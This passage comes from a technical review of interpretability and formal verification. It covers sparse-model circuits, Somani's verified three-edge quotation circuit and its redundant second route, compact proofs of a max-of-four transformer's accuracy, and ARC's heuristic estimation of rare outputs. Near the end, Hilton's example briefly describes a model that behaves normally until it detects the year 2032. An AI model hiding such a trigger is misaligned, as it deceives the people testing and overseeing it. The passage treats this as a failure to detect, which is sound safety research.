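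In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations instead of weights. Their model, trained on children's stories, lets only eight of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer be active at once. For 14 of 15 test prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability of the model's prediction. The median circuit had 12 neurons. Each circuit explains one prediction, but not the attention patterns, because it contains only MLP neurons.

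### Small circuits the model may not use

A search for the smallest circuit that does a task can find one that the model doesn't rely on. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with natural language and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

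In another task, the circuit had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The two names in the training prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The complete model was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so that shortcut cannot be its main method. Yet many of the 77 successful searches returned circuits that got almost all of those prompts wrong.

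Normalisation is part of the problem. A circuit with few nodes writes less to the residual stream, so the final normalisation step scales its output up more, and a slight preference for the right answer becomes a strong one. When Drori fixed the scaling at the original model's values, the circuits became much larger, but in one of two models they generalised even worse. Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero, and says that setting them to their average values might have given more faithful circuits, with around 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. One commenter on the post recommends removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, because removing them all at once lets the search exploit nodes whose effects happen to cancel.

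These results count against the search method rather than against sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) removed one weight at a time instead of studying circuits. A language model then described each weight with a short Python function that predicts where in a text the weight matters. The description passed if restoring the weight only at those places reversed at least 75% of the increase in the model's loss, and restoring it everywhere else reversed at most 25%. On new text, descriptions passed reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights sampled from two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense ones. Sparse training seems to make weights more readable, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no adequate short description.

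### Four properties of a circuit

After the small quotation-mark model described earlier, Somani studied a model the size of GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. The single-author preprint defines four properties for a circuit on a declared list of inputs.

| Property | What must be true | For closing quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit makes the same choice as a reference program on every input | It always chooses the mark that matches the opening one |
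| Invariance | Inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same choice | Changing the quoted text doesn't change the mark |
| Edge necessity | Deleting any one edge changes the choice on at least one input | Every connection matters to some prompt |
| Robustness | No change of up to ε in each number of the circuit's final residual stream alters the choice | The right mark wins by a safe margin |

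The choice is only between the two closing marks, so the properties hold even if the model assigns a higher probability to some third token. Invariance follows from equivalence whenever the reference program ignores the irrelevant differences, so it is not separate evidence about the quotation-mark circuit.

Robustness has a simple formula if no normalisation follows the final residual stream. Suppose the stream holds two numbers and the model subtracts the second from the first to get the right mark's lead over the wrong one. If the lead is 0.04, changing each number by up to ε can reduce it by at most 2ε, so the model still picks the right mark for any ε below 0.02. In general, ε must be below the lead divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' unembedding weights.

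### Removing the operations that obstruct a solver

Ordinary normalisation divides activations by their standard deviation, which depends on the input, so a solver has to handle square roots and division. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both vary with the input. A solver for linear arithmetic can handle 3x + 2y but not x·y, and each comparison of a query with a key in this model adds up many products like x·y.

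Somani first replaced normalisation with BandNorm, an operation made of linear pieces. This raised the model's loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.318. BandNorm could also prevent a proof of robustness, because a small change to an activation might move the activation from one linear piece to another. That is why the verifier returned "unknown" on the retrained small model.

Removing normalisation worked better. Somani trained a model with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax, and with MLP functions made of two straight lines. These changes raised the loss by 0.063 compared with the ordinary model. Over 5,000 further training steps, Somani replaced all 25 normalisation steps with fixed scaling and merged it into the neighbouring weights, which raised the loss by a further 0.0087. A model without normalisation also can't rescale a small circuit's output in the way Drori described.

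To eliminate the query-key products, Somani replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with short programs that compute where each head reads from, using only the tokens and their positions. Each program is narrower than the RASP programs described earlier because it replaces only one head's attention pattern. The head keeps the learned matrices that determine what information it copies. In the small model, removing normalisation cut the number of logical statements per edge from about 113,000 to 66,000, and program heads reduced it to about 31,000.

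### Circuits that were almost exact

Before building a circuit, Somani searched the model without normalisation for existing circuits that close a quotation or choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. A pilot seemed to succeed on 128 prompts, but these turned out to be 16 templates repeated eight times. In each of three later rounds, Somani chose a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it once on fresh ones. The next round's selection set included every prompt already used.

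| Prompts used for selection | Fresh prompts | Quotation circuit | Bracket circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 correct | 247 correct |
| 512 | 256 | 256 correct | 255 correct |
| 768 | 512 | 511 correct, with 17 edges | 512 correct, with 340 edges |

The final bracket circuit was exact on the fresh prompts only because it kept all 144 attention heads. The circuits that missed even one prompt were useful approximations of the rule, but not equivalent to it. The two perfect scores for quotations are also weaker evidence than they look, because a circuit that fails on one prompt in 512 has about a 61% chance of passing a random test of 256 prompts.

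Both tasks require the model to find an opening symbol and copy its type, so the difficulty of the algorithm doesn't explain why brackets needed so many more components. Somani concludes that the model distributes the two behaviours differently. The search method may also have contributed to the gap, since it set everything outside the circuit to zero.

### Building a three-edge circuit

Somani then stopped testing on fresh prompts and defined the domain as the 1,280 prompts from the last round, half with single quotation marks and half with double. The selected quotation circuit contained two attention heads, one in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from zero), and Somani replaced both with programs.

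The replacements introduced errors, so the model needed more training. When Somani retrained all of it, the model learned to give the right answers without the two programs, and deleting them changed none of its choices. Training penalties meant to make the programs necessary didn't solve this. Somani therefore froze every weight outside the two program heads and trained only the matrices inside them. Deleting those heads also deletes the trained matrices, so this training can't have created a new way around the programs.

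A final search found that the layer 9 head was unnecessary. The remaining circuit runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to the program head in layer 7, and then to the scores for the two closing marks. It broadly resembles the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse model.

All four properties hold for this circuit on all 1,280 prompts. Deleting any of the three edges makes the circuit give the wrong answer on the 640 prompts with one type of mark. This is expected because the edges form a single chain, so any cut stops information about the opening mark from reaching the output. Robustness holds for ε = 0.01, and the smallest safe limit on any prompt is about 0.015.

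The whole check took 66.61 seconds, and the solver spent no measurable time searching. Fixing a prompt also fixes the positions the program head reads from and the linear piece that applies to each MLP neuron, so the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions. An earlier encoding, which kept every intermediate step as a variable, took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt. As in the small model, running every prompt could show everything the check proves except robustness.

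### A quotation rule that failed

Somani also tested explanations of two circuits from Gao and colleagues' sparse models without altering the circuits. For each circuit, Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate it, searched for a short program that matched the examples, and used a solver to compare the program with the network over a larger set of abstract inputs.

For brackets, the solver proved that the program and the small network imitating the circuit always agree on that set. How far this proof applies to the circuit itself depends on how well the network imitates it. For quotations, the program had matched every example, but the solver found a counterexample consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The circuit and its imitation chose a single closing mark, while the program chose a double one. This rules out every program that the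 search template could produce, though a program of another form might still be right.

### The other route to the answer

The three-edge proof doesn't establish how the model closed quotations before Somani changed it. The program head follows a rule that Somani installed, and its matrices were trained on the same 1,280 prompts that the proof covers. Somani doesn't claim that the original attention head followed the program or that the original model contained a three-edge circuit. The solver found a failure on a short artificial input outside the domain.

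A more serious problem appeared when Somani set the two original heads to zero in the model without normalisation, before installing any programs. The model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, or 98.1%. Deleting both program heads from the finished model gives the same result. The heads are therefore needed for the right answer on only 24 prompts, even though the three-edge circuit can't work without one of them. Removing the whole selected circuit, including its other components, left 710 correct answers, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. The model's other route to the answer therefore probably shares some of those components, such as the first MLP.

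None of the four properties could have revealed this redundancy, because they all describe the circuit on its own. Even edge necessity means only that the circuit fails without an edge, and the complete model may still work without it. If an engineer deleted the verified head to stop the model closing quotations, the model would almost always still close them. An auditor who knew from the proof that the circuit never errs would still have to examine the other route, because the model's output combines the contributions of both.

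Redundancy is common in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single heads across model sizes and families, though it was usually incomplete. The second route in Somani's model may work the same way, doing little until someone removes the heads. It could equally be active all the time, and counting correct answers after removing the heads can't show which is true.

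Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that models in normal operation have several complete circuits for the same task. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes a sentence with the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Each gave the right name on every test with everything else set to zero. They also found a circuit of three edges. When they banned any one of those edges, they could still find another good circuit.

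Deleting either of the two large circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance, although most of the other circuit was still in place. This is odd if the other circuit normally does the task independently. The edges the two circuits share may be crucial, or each circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. Drori's nonsense task is a reason to take the second explanation seriously, since a search that can switch off most of a network may assemble a circuit that the network never uses.

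Two circuits with different edges may also carry out the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. Whether two circuits count as the same can also depend on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to predict steps in formal proofs. The circuits of a dense and a sparse model seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. The overlap between their connections was low, sometimes close to chance.

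Sparse training may reduce redundancy without eliminating it. When Gao and colleagues deleted only the few nodes in their circuits from the sparse model, performance on the tasks collapsed. But in the bracket-counting model, two attention layers wrote nearly the same signal to the residual stream. To simplify the circuit, the researchers removed one layer's contribution by hand and scaled up the other's.

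## Proving a model's accuracy from an account of its mechanism

Somani's three-edge proof left out the model's other route to the answer. A proof about the whole model's accuracy must account for every component, because any of them might change an answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to grade explanations of how a model works. Someone who understands the model should need far less computation to prove its accuracy than running it on every input would take. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both. Jason Gross, who led this work, is not the Gross who developed LLMchecker.

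### Proof length and tightness

For a model M, the theorem has the form

average of f(l, M(t)) ≥ b

Here t is an input from the domain, l is its correct answer, and f is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The left side is the model's true accuracy, and b is a sound lower bound on it.

The proof consists of a program C, which reads the model's weights and returns a number, and a general argument that this number is never higher than the true accuracy of any model with the same architecture. Running C on a particular model gives its bound b. Researchers use their explanation of the model's mechanism to design C, but the general argument doesn't depend on that explanation being right. If the explanation is wrong about a model, C still returns a valid bound, though probably a low one.

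The general argument is tiny compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes to run C. They measure tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy. The length includes only the work of checking the proof, not the time researchers spend studying the model beforehand.

Two extreme proofs of a model's accuracy need no explanation of how the model works. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the longest proof, while stating that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation but is useless. Gross explained to Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) that a straight line joins these extremes if proven accuracy is plotted against computation. For example, running a perfect model on half the inputs, and assuming it fails on the rest, proves an accuracy of at least 50%.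 An explanation is useful only if it leads to a proof above that line, which establishes a higher accuracy with the same computation.

For the parts of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, the proof uses worst-case ablation, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. It replaces their values with whichever possible values do the most damage, rather than with zero, an average or values from another input. Suppose the explained part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 5 points, and the unexplained part can change the lead by anything from −2 to 1. The lead is then at least 3, so the answer is certainly right. If the range were −6 to 1, the lead could fall to −1, so the proof would count the input as a failure even if the unexplained part doesn't actually lower the lead by 6 on that input.

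### A model that finds the largest of four numbers

The main experiment uses a very simple transformer, with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and no normalisation. The model takes a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and its task is to output the largest. Each number is one token, so the vocabulary has 64 tokens. The residual stream holds 32 values at each position. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues chose a length of four because it was the longest for which they could run the model on every possible sequence.

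The researchers trained 151 copies of the model from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of all possible sequences. The copies' average accuracy over all possible sequences was 0.9992.

The models find the largest number by attending to it and copying it. Increasing a number by one raises its attention score by an average of 1.236. After the softmax, a number therefore receives about e^1.236, or 3.4, times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the sequence 7, 20, 18, 19, this would put about 73% of the attention on 20, 21% on 19, 6% on 18 and almost none on 7.

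The head then adds to the output score of each number it attends to. If it attends to only one number, that number's score ends up about 22 points above the average of the others. In the example, 20 gets 73% of the attention and gains about 16 points, while 19 gets 21% and gains about 5, so the model answers 20. Copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of those numbers.

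To check this account, Gross and colleagues examined the table of attention scores for every pair of final token and attended token. A singular value decomposition rewrites a table as a sum of patterns, each a column multiplied by a row. A table with only one such pattern has rank one. In this table, the strongest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the second. Its column was nearly constant and its row rose steadily with the attended number, so the score depends almost entirely on how large that number is.

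Position hardly affects the model's average accuracy. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero raised it from 0.9992 to 0.9993. That would satisfy an ordinary ablation test, but a proof still has to bound the harm this part could do on every sequence.

### Covering many sequences with one calculation

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof programs and ran them on all 151 models. The table gives average results for six of the programs. The last column, which counts what each proof leaves unexplained, is defined below.

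| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean-and-difference step | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with rank-one attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

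The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the final one and one other. In place of 5, 12, 30, 20, it checks 5, 5, 30, 20 and 12, 12, 30, 20, which keep the 30 and the final 20 and fill the other places with copies of a single number. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 12 can't make the output worse than the worse of the two does alone. If the model is right on all these simpler sequences, it must be right on the original. The proof is called cubic because the number of combinations of three numbers grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

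Gross told Filan that this step requires knowing only that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the tokens, so the accuracy it guarantees, 0.953, is a lower bound. The model is right on nearly all of the other 4.7% of sequences too, but this proof can't establish that.

The sub-cubic proof no longer considers the third number separately. A number three below the largest receives only about a fortieth as much attention, so it hardly matters which number it is. The proof therefore groups all numbers that are at least a certain gap below the largest and assumes the most harmful one. If the largest number is 30 and the gap is 3, the group contains every number up to 27. The proof counts the sequence 5, 29, 30, 20 as a failure because 29 is too close to 30. In the model the researchers studied most closely, relying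 on the gaps left out about 6.9% of sequences. Finding the best gaps by the obvious method takes longer than the brute-force proof, but this search doesn't count towards the proof's length because the proof only has to check the gaps.

The sub-cubic proof takes about two million operations, fewer than the number of possible sequences, yet it guarantees the right answer on 70% of them. The advantage over brute force grows quickly as inputs get longer. For sequences of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

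### The mean-and-difference step

One algebraic step doubles the sub-cubic guarantee, from 0.349 to 0.702, at almost no cost. It applies when the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts that share a variable. Write the parts as f(x, y) and g(y, z), where x could be the final token, y a wrong answer that might win, and z the largest token. Checking every combination of x, y and z would take cubic time, so the proof may look at only two variables at once. Suppose the values are:

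| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f when x = 1 | 10 | 0 |
| f when x = 2 | 11 | 1 |
| g when z = 1 | 0 | 10 |
| g when z = 2 | 1 | 11 |

The smallest possible value of f + g is 10, because f is large whenever g is small. Minimizing f and g separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, which is a valid lower bound but far too low, because it combines f at y = 2 with g at y = 1, and y can't have both values at once.

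The mean-and-difference step averages f over x, which gives 10.5 for y = 1 and 0.5 for y = 2. It adds these averages to g and takes the smallest result, 10.5. It then finds how far f can fall below its average, 0.5. The new bound is 10.5 − 0.5 = 10, which is the exact answer.

The step works well here because f depends strongly on y and only slightly on x. If f varied as much with x as with y, the bound would still be valid but could be no better than the simple one, or worse. In the max-of-four models, the direct contribution of the final token to the output scores hardly depends on which token it is. The researchers had learned this by studying the models, so they knew where the step would help.

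### Counting what is unexplained

Unexplained dimensionality measures how much of a model's behaviour a proof treats as a black box. It is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the behaviour completely, if the structure assumed in the proof is right. A function that returns two numbers for each of 64 tokens, with no known pattern, has 128 unexplained dimensions.

The brute-force proof treats the whole model as a black box that returns 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences, which leaves 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions. In the cubic proof, the unexplained parts are three 64 × 64 tables and two 64 × 4 tables, which have 12,800 entries in total, or about 2¹⁴. Replacing the table of attention scores with a rank-one pattern reduces its 4,096 entries to 128, enough for one row and one column.

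Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions generally took fewer operations, a correlation that Gross and colleagues call suggestive. The count of unexplained dimensions depends on which steps a researcher treats as black boxes, so it measures the proof, and only indirectly anyone's understanding. The trend also has exceptions. Using rank-one attention roughly halves the unexplained dimensions, but at this size the proof takes more operations because the decomposition has to be checked.

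### Whether an accuracy bound verifies reasoning

All these theorems are about the model's outputs. The brute-force proof gives the strongest guarantee but reveals nothing about attention. So a guaranteed accuracy of 0.953 doesn't by itself verify how the model finds the largest number.

Gross and colleagues argue that a proof gives evidence about a model's mechanism when it is short and also guarantees high accuracy. A short proof has to treat many inputs alike, so it can guarantee high accuracy only if the model treats them alike too. They tested this by comparing models under the same type of proof. Rank-one proofs of equal length guaranteed higher accuracy for models whose attention scores were closer to rank one. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for about 41% of the variation between models. They also failed to shorten the part of the proof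 about copying, which was the part of the mechanism they understood least. Gross told Filan of a similar pattern in later work, where each obstacle to a shorter proof turned out to be something he had only thought he understood.

Proof length also penalises the vague hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing too easily. For example, the claim that the whole network matters amounts to a brute-force proof, which has the worst possible length. The description "it computes the maximum" is short and almost perfectly accurate, but it leaves out how the model does this. It doesn't give a short proof either, because the proof would still have to show that these particular weights compute the maximum.

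A short proof with a high bound is good evidence against memorisation. If a model had stored 16.8 million unrelated answers, no calculation of two million operations could confirm 70% of them. But there are several reasons to doubt that the score can identify the algorithm the model uses instead.

The cubic proof has by far the best balance of length and tightness, but it uses the least of the mechanism. It works even if no one knows that attention rises with the size of the number. As the proofs use more of the explanation, the accuracy they guarantee falls to 0.702 and then to about 0.3. Across all the proofs, more understanding went with looser bounds, although within each type of proof a more faithful explanation gave tighter ones. Gross and colleagues attribute the looser bounds to compression, since a shorter account nearly always discards some detail.

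A low bound is also ambiguous, because it depends partly on the algebra used to derive it. The mean-and-difference step doubled the guarantee for the same models with the same mechanism. Two different explanations might also lead to equally short and tight proofs. The theorem does not exclude this, and Méloux and colleagues found networks in which different algorithms passed the same test perfectly. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models.

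The proof's steps are better evidence about the mechanism than its conclusion. To certify a group of sequences, the sub-cubic program calculates a lower limit on the attention the largest number receives and an upper limit on how much the other numbers can interfere with the correct answer. Both limits describe the model's internals, hold for every sequence in the group, and don't rely on an alignment map trained to fit the algorithm. To verify the mechanism, one could state these limits as the theorem and derive the accuracy bound from them.

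They would also have to close two gaps. Gross and colleagues wrote the general argument on paper rather than in a program that checks proofs. The argument also ignores rounding, which the researchers expect existing methods to handle but leave to future work.

### How small errors compound

Most of the work in these proofs goes into the parts the explanation leaves out. Gross told Filan that "essentially all" of the proof in his toy examples deals with error terms. In the max-of-four models, the errors are small, but proving this is difficult.

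The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices: the embeddings of the final token, the query matrix, the key matrix, and the embeddings of the attended tokens. Removing the strongest patterns from each matrix leaves four matrices that look like random noise. In the model the researchers studied most closely, the product of these four is an error that can change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most about 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by one changes its score by about 7, so the error can't make the model attend more to 19 than to 20.

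Multiplying out the matrices takes more operations than the shortest proofs allow. Without doing so, a proof has to limit the errors from simpler facts about each matrix, and the result depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Limit on the error | Equivalent steps in number size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Bound the differences within rows, after partial multiplication | 5.67 | 0.8 |
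| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a list of numbers | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences within rows, with no multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 396 |

Every limit in the table is sound, but the last one would allow an error larger than the whole range from 0 to 63, so a proof that used it could guarantee almost nothing. With the limit of 97, the largest number must be at least 15 above all the others before a proof can guarantee that it receives the most attention. About 36% of sequences meet this condition. This helps explain why, of two otherwise similar proofs for this model, the one using the limit of 5.67 guaranteed an accuracy of 0.635 and the one using 97 guaranteed only 0.293.

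The limits grow because a proof must allow for the possibility that all the errors are in the same direction. If we add 100 numbers that are each 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the total is usually around 1 in size, but it could be 10, so the worst case is ten times the typical one. If the same thing happens at three successive stages, the worst case is a thousand times the typical one, even though the actual errors are no larger.

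For a one-layer model, a proof can avoid the problem by multiplying out the matrices. This does not work when there are MLPs between the matrices, because the proof must then account for how the errors affect each non-linear function. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up across layers. If so, even a complete account of what a model does right might not give a short proof. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour. Gross also told Filan about projects that fine-tune a model to suppress the noise. This would make a proof easier, but the proof would be about a different model, as with Somani's changes.

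### Group operations, modular addition and larger models

Two later studies applied the method to harder tasks. Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross, in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined networks that learn group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the same set. For example, the rotations and reflections of a square form a group, because doing one after another always has the same effect as a single rotation or reflection. Gross told Filan that the proof has two stages. The first uses the group's symmetry to show that an idealised version of the network always gives the right answer, and by what margin. The second shows that the real weights are close enough to the ideal ones that the resulting error stays within that margin. The first stage takes very little computation, while the second takes about as much as running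 the network several times.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross) explains an MLP that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by a fixed number. Earlier accounts described the sines and cosines on either side of the MLP but not what the MLP itself does. In this account, its neurons carry out numerical integration. Each neuron contributes one box, and the boxes' total area approximates the area under a curve that repeats around a circle.

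This account shortens the proof because the area is the same from any starting point on the circle. Considering a different possible answer has the same effect as rearranging the neurons, so one calculation covers all the answers. According to Gross, the length of this part of the proof is roughly the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than their product. With 10,000 of each, that would be 20,000 instead of 100 million. However, he told Filan that the bounds "are actually not that tight". Some boxes overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and the researchers couldn't explain why these errors cancel as well as they do, so the proof has to allow for them not cancelling.

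For language models, Gross described an early project using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the residual streams of all layers at once. The proof would first calculate the model's loss as if the crosscoder described the model perfectly. It would then bound the crosscoder's errors and check how much each pair of features interacts, instead of checking every text separately. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of features, so a crosscoder with 24,576 features, as many as the GPT-2 autoencoders described earlier, would need about 600 million runs of the model. The method would save work only on a dataset with more inputs than that. Gross acknowledged that the proof might be no shorter than one by brute force. He expected the bounds to be useless as guarantees, and planned to use the calculation to find which interactions between features an explanation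 most needs to cover.

It is also harder to choose what to prove about a language model, because there is no formula for the right answer. Gross proposed starting with the average loss on a dataset, or with a second model's judgement of whether each output is safe. Filan objected that a bound on average loss doesn't address rare catastrophic outputs, or ones that look good but aren't. Gross replied that the theorem could cover a much broader set of inputs, and that people could learn from a short proof why the outputs look good. Covering more inputs makes the proof harder to find, and learning from the proof requires people to understand it as well as check it.

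Gross said in the same interview that he didn't expect short proofs about unaltered deployed language models. The realistic exception would be a proof close to brute force that saves a little work by merging nearly identical inputs, such as two texts that differ only in the capitalisation of a word. He saw no fundamental obstacle to short proofs about models that developers are willing to change, at considerable cost, for uses where failure would be serious enough to justify it.

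## Estimating behaviour from the weights without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks because worst-case errors compound in proofs. It proposes instead formal estimates that anyone can revise by pointing out something the estimate left out. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation.

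Proofs often fail because it is hard to prove that something has no pattern. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate. ARC wants to treat a network's weights the same way, assuming they have no structure except what someone has found.

### Independent until shown otherwise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the basic rule, which is to assume that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument that they aren't. Suppose features A and B are each active on 1% of inputs, and we want to know how often both are active. The exact answer is

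P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B) + Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov, is zero if the features are independent. With no further information, we set it to zero and get 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If someone then finds that the two features always fire together, the covariance is 0.0099 and the estimate rises to 1%. If they never fire together, the estimate falls to zero. A proof that used only the two frequencies could establish no more than that the answer lies between 0% and 1%.

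Researchers who study circuits already reason like this. When they find that one neuron detects curves and feeds another, they assume that no unnoticed neuron cancels the signal. ARC also made a heuristic estimate of the accuracy of the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

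There is still no general procedure for making these estimates. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is to find one that accepts the intuitively valid arguments without accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates for some kind of network were usually 10% too low, those estimates should already have been higher.

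### Surprise accounting

ARC grades explanations by counting surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a correct guess about a coin toss is worth one bit. The total for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the things that had to "work out" for the explanation to hold, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given that explanation.

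ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with two halves. Each half has seven AND or OR gates and takes the same eight true-or-false inputs. NOT gates flip some of the signals, and a final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Its own cost | Surprise left | Total |
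|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been true or false, so each carries one bit. An OR gate is true for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so knowing that the outputs come from an OR gate reduces each "true" to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR adds one bit, because it could have been an AND.

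The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to describe, one for each pair of matching places in the two halves. It implies that the halves tend slightly to disagree, which raises the chance of a "true" from 75% to about 78%. This saves barely more bits than the description uses. The last pattern takes seven bits to describe and completes the explanation, because one half is then the exact negation of the other, and "X or not X" is always true.

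A table of all 256 outputs would leave no surprise, but writing it down would take 256 bits, the same total as having no explanation. The method therefore penalises explanations that are as long as the data. ARC still accepts a lookup table as good enough if a network has memorised unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower total. ARC counts a behaviour as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model, though that number is hard to measure for a trained network.

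### Outputs too rare to sample

ARC mainly intends to use these estimates to predict rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests today would almost never trigger the failure, even though every input might trigger it in 2032.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods of estimating how often a given token would be a model's top choice. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and random inputs of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and kind of input, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned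 zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target token more likely, then corrects for the change. If an input that produces the token is 10,000 times as likely under the altered distribution, each hit on it counts as one ten-thousandth of a hit. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final activation on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then relies on the presumption of independence to pair every first part with every second part. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, enough to include very rare events.

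Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the decomposition, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop methods like the decomposition, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output. If a model computes the cryptographic hash function SHA-256, for example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random immediately gives that output's probability. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them.

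Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise both the independence assumption and the way Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y is x², their correlation is zero, but x = 1 guarantees y = 1. The probability that both equal 1 is 1/3, but assuming independence gives 2/9. In the language models, assuming independence mostly led to overestimates, which were largest for the rarest tokens.

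To score each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. They did this partly because their score was undefined for estimates of zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event by setting a series of easier thresholds and multiplying the chances of passing each one. Its estimates were less biased than the decomposition's, but more scattered. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, the decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. The new method also assumes independence, since it fits a separate distribution to each coordinate of the activations, and this made some of its estimates far too low.

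Wu and Hilton had already named independence as a condition for the decomposition to work well, and called the method an early proof of concept. That is a fair answer to the first criticism, but it is still unclear how anyone would notice that the condition had failed on a real model.

### Competing with random sampling

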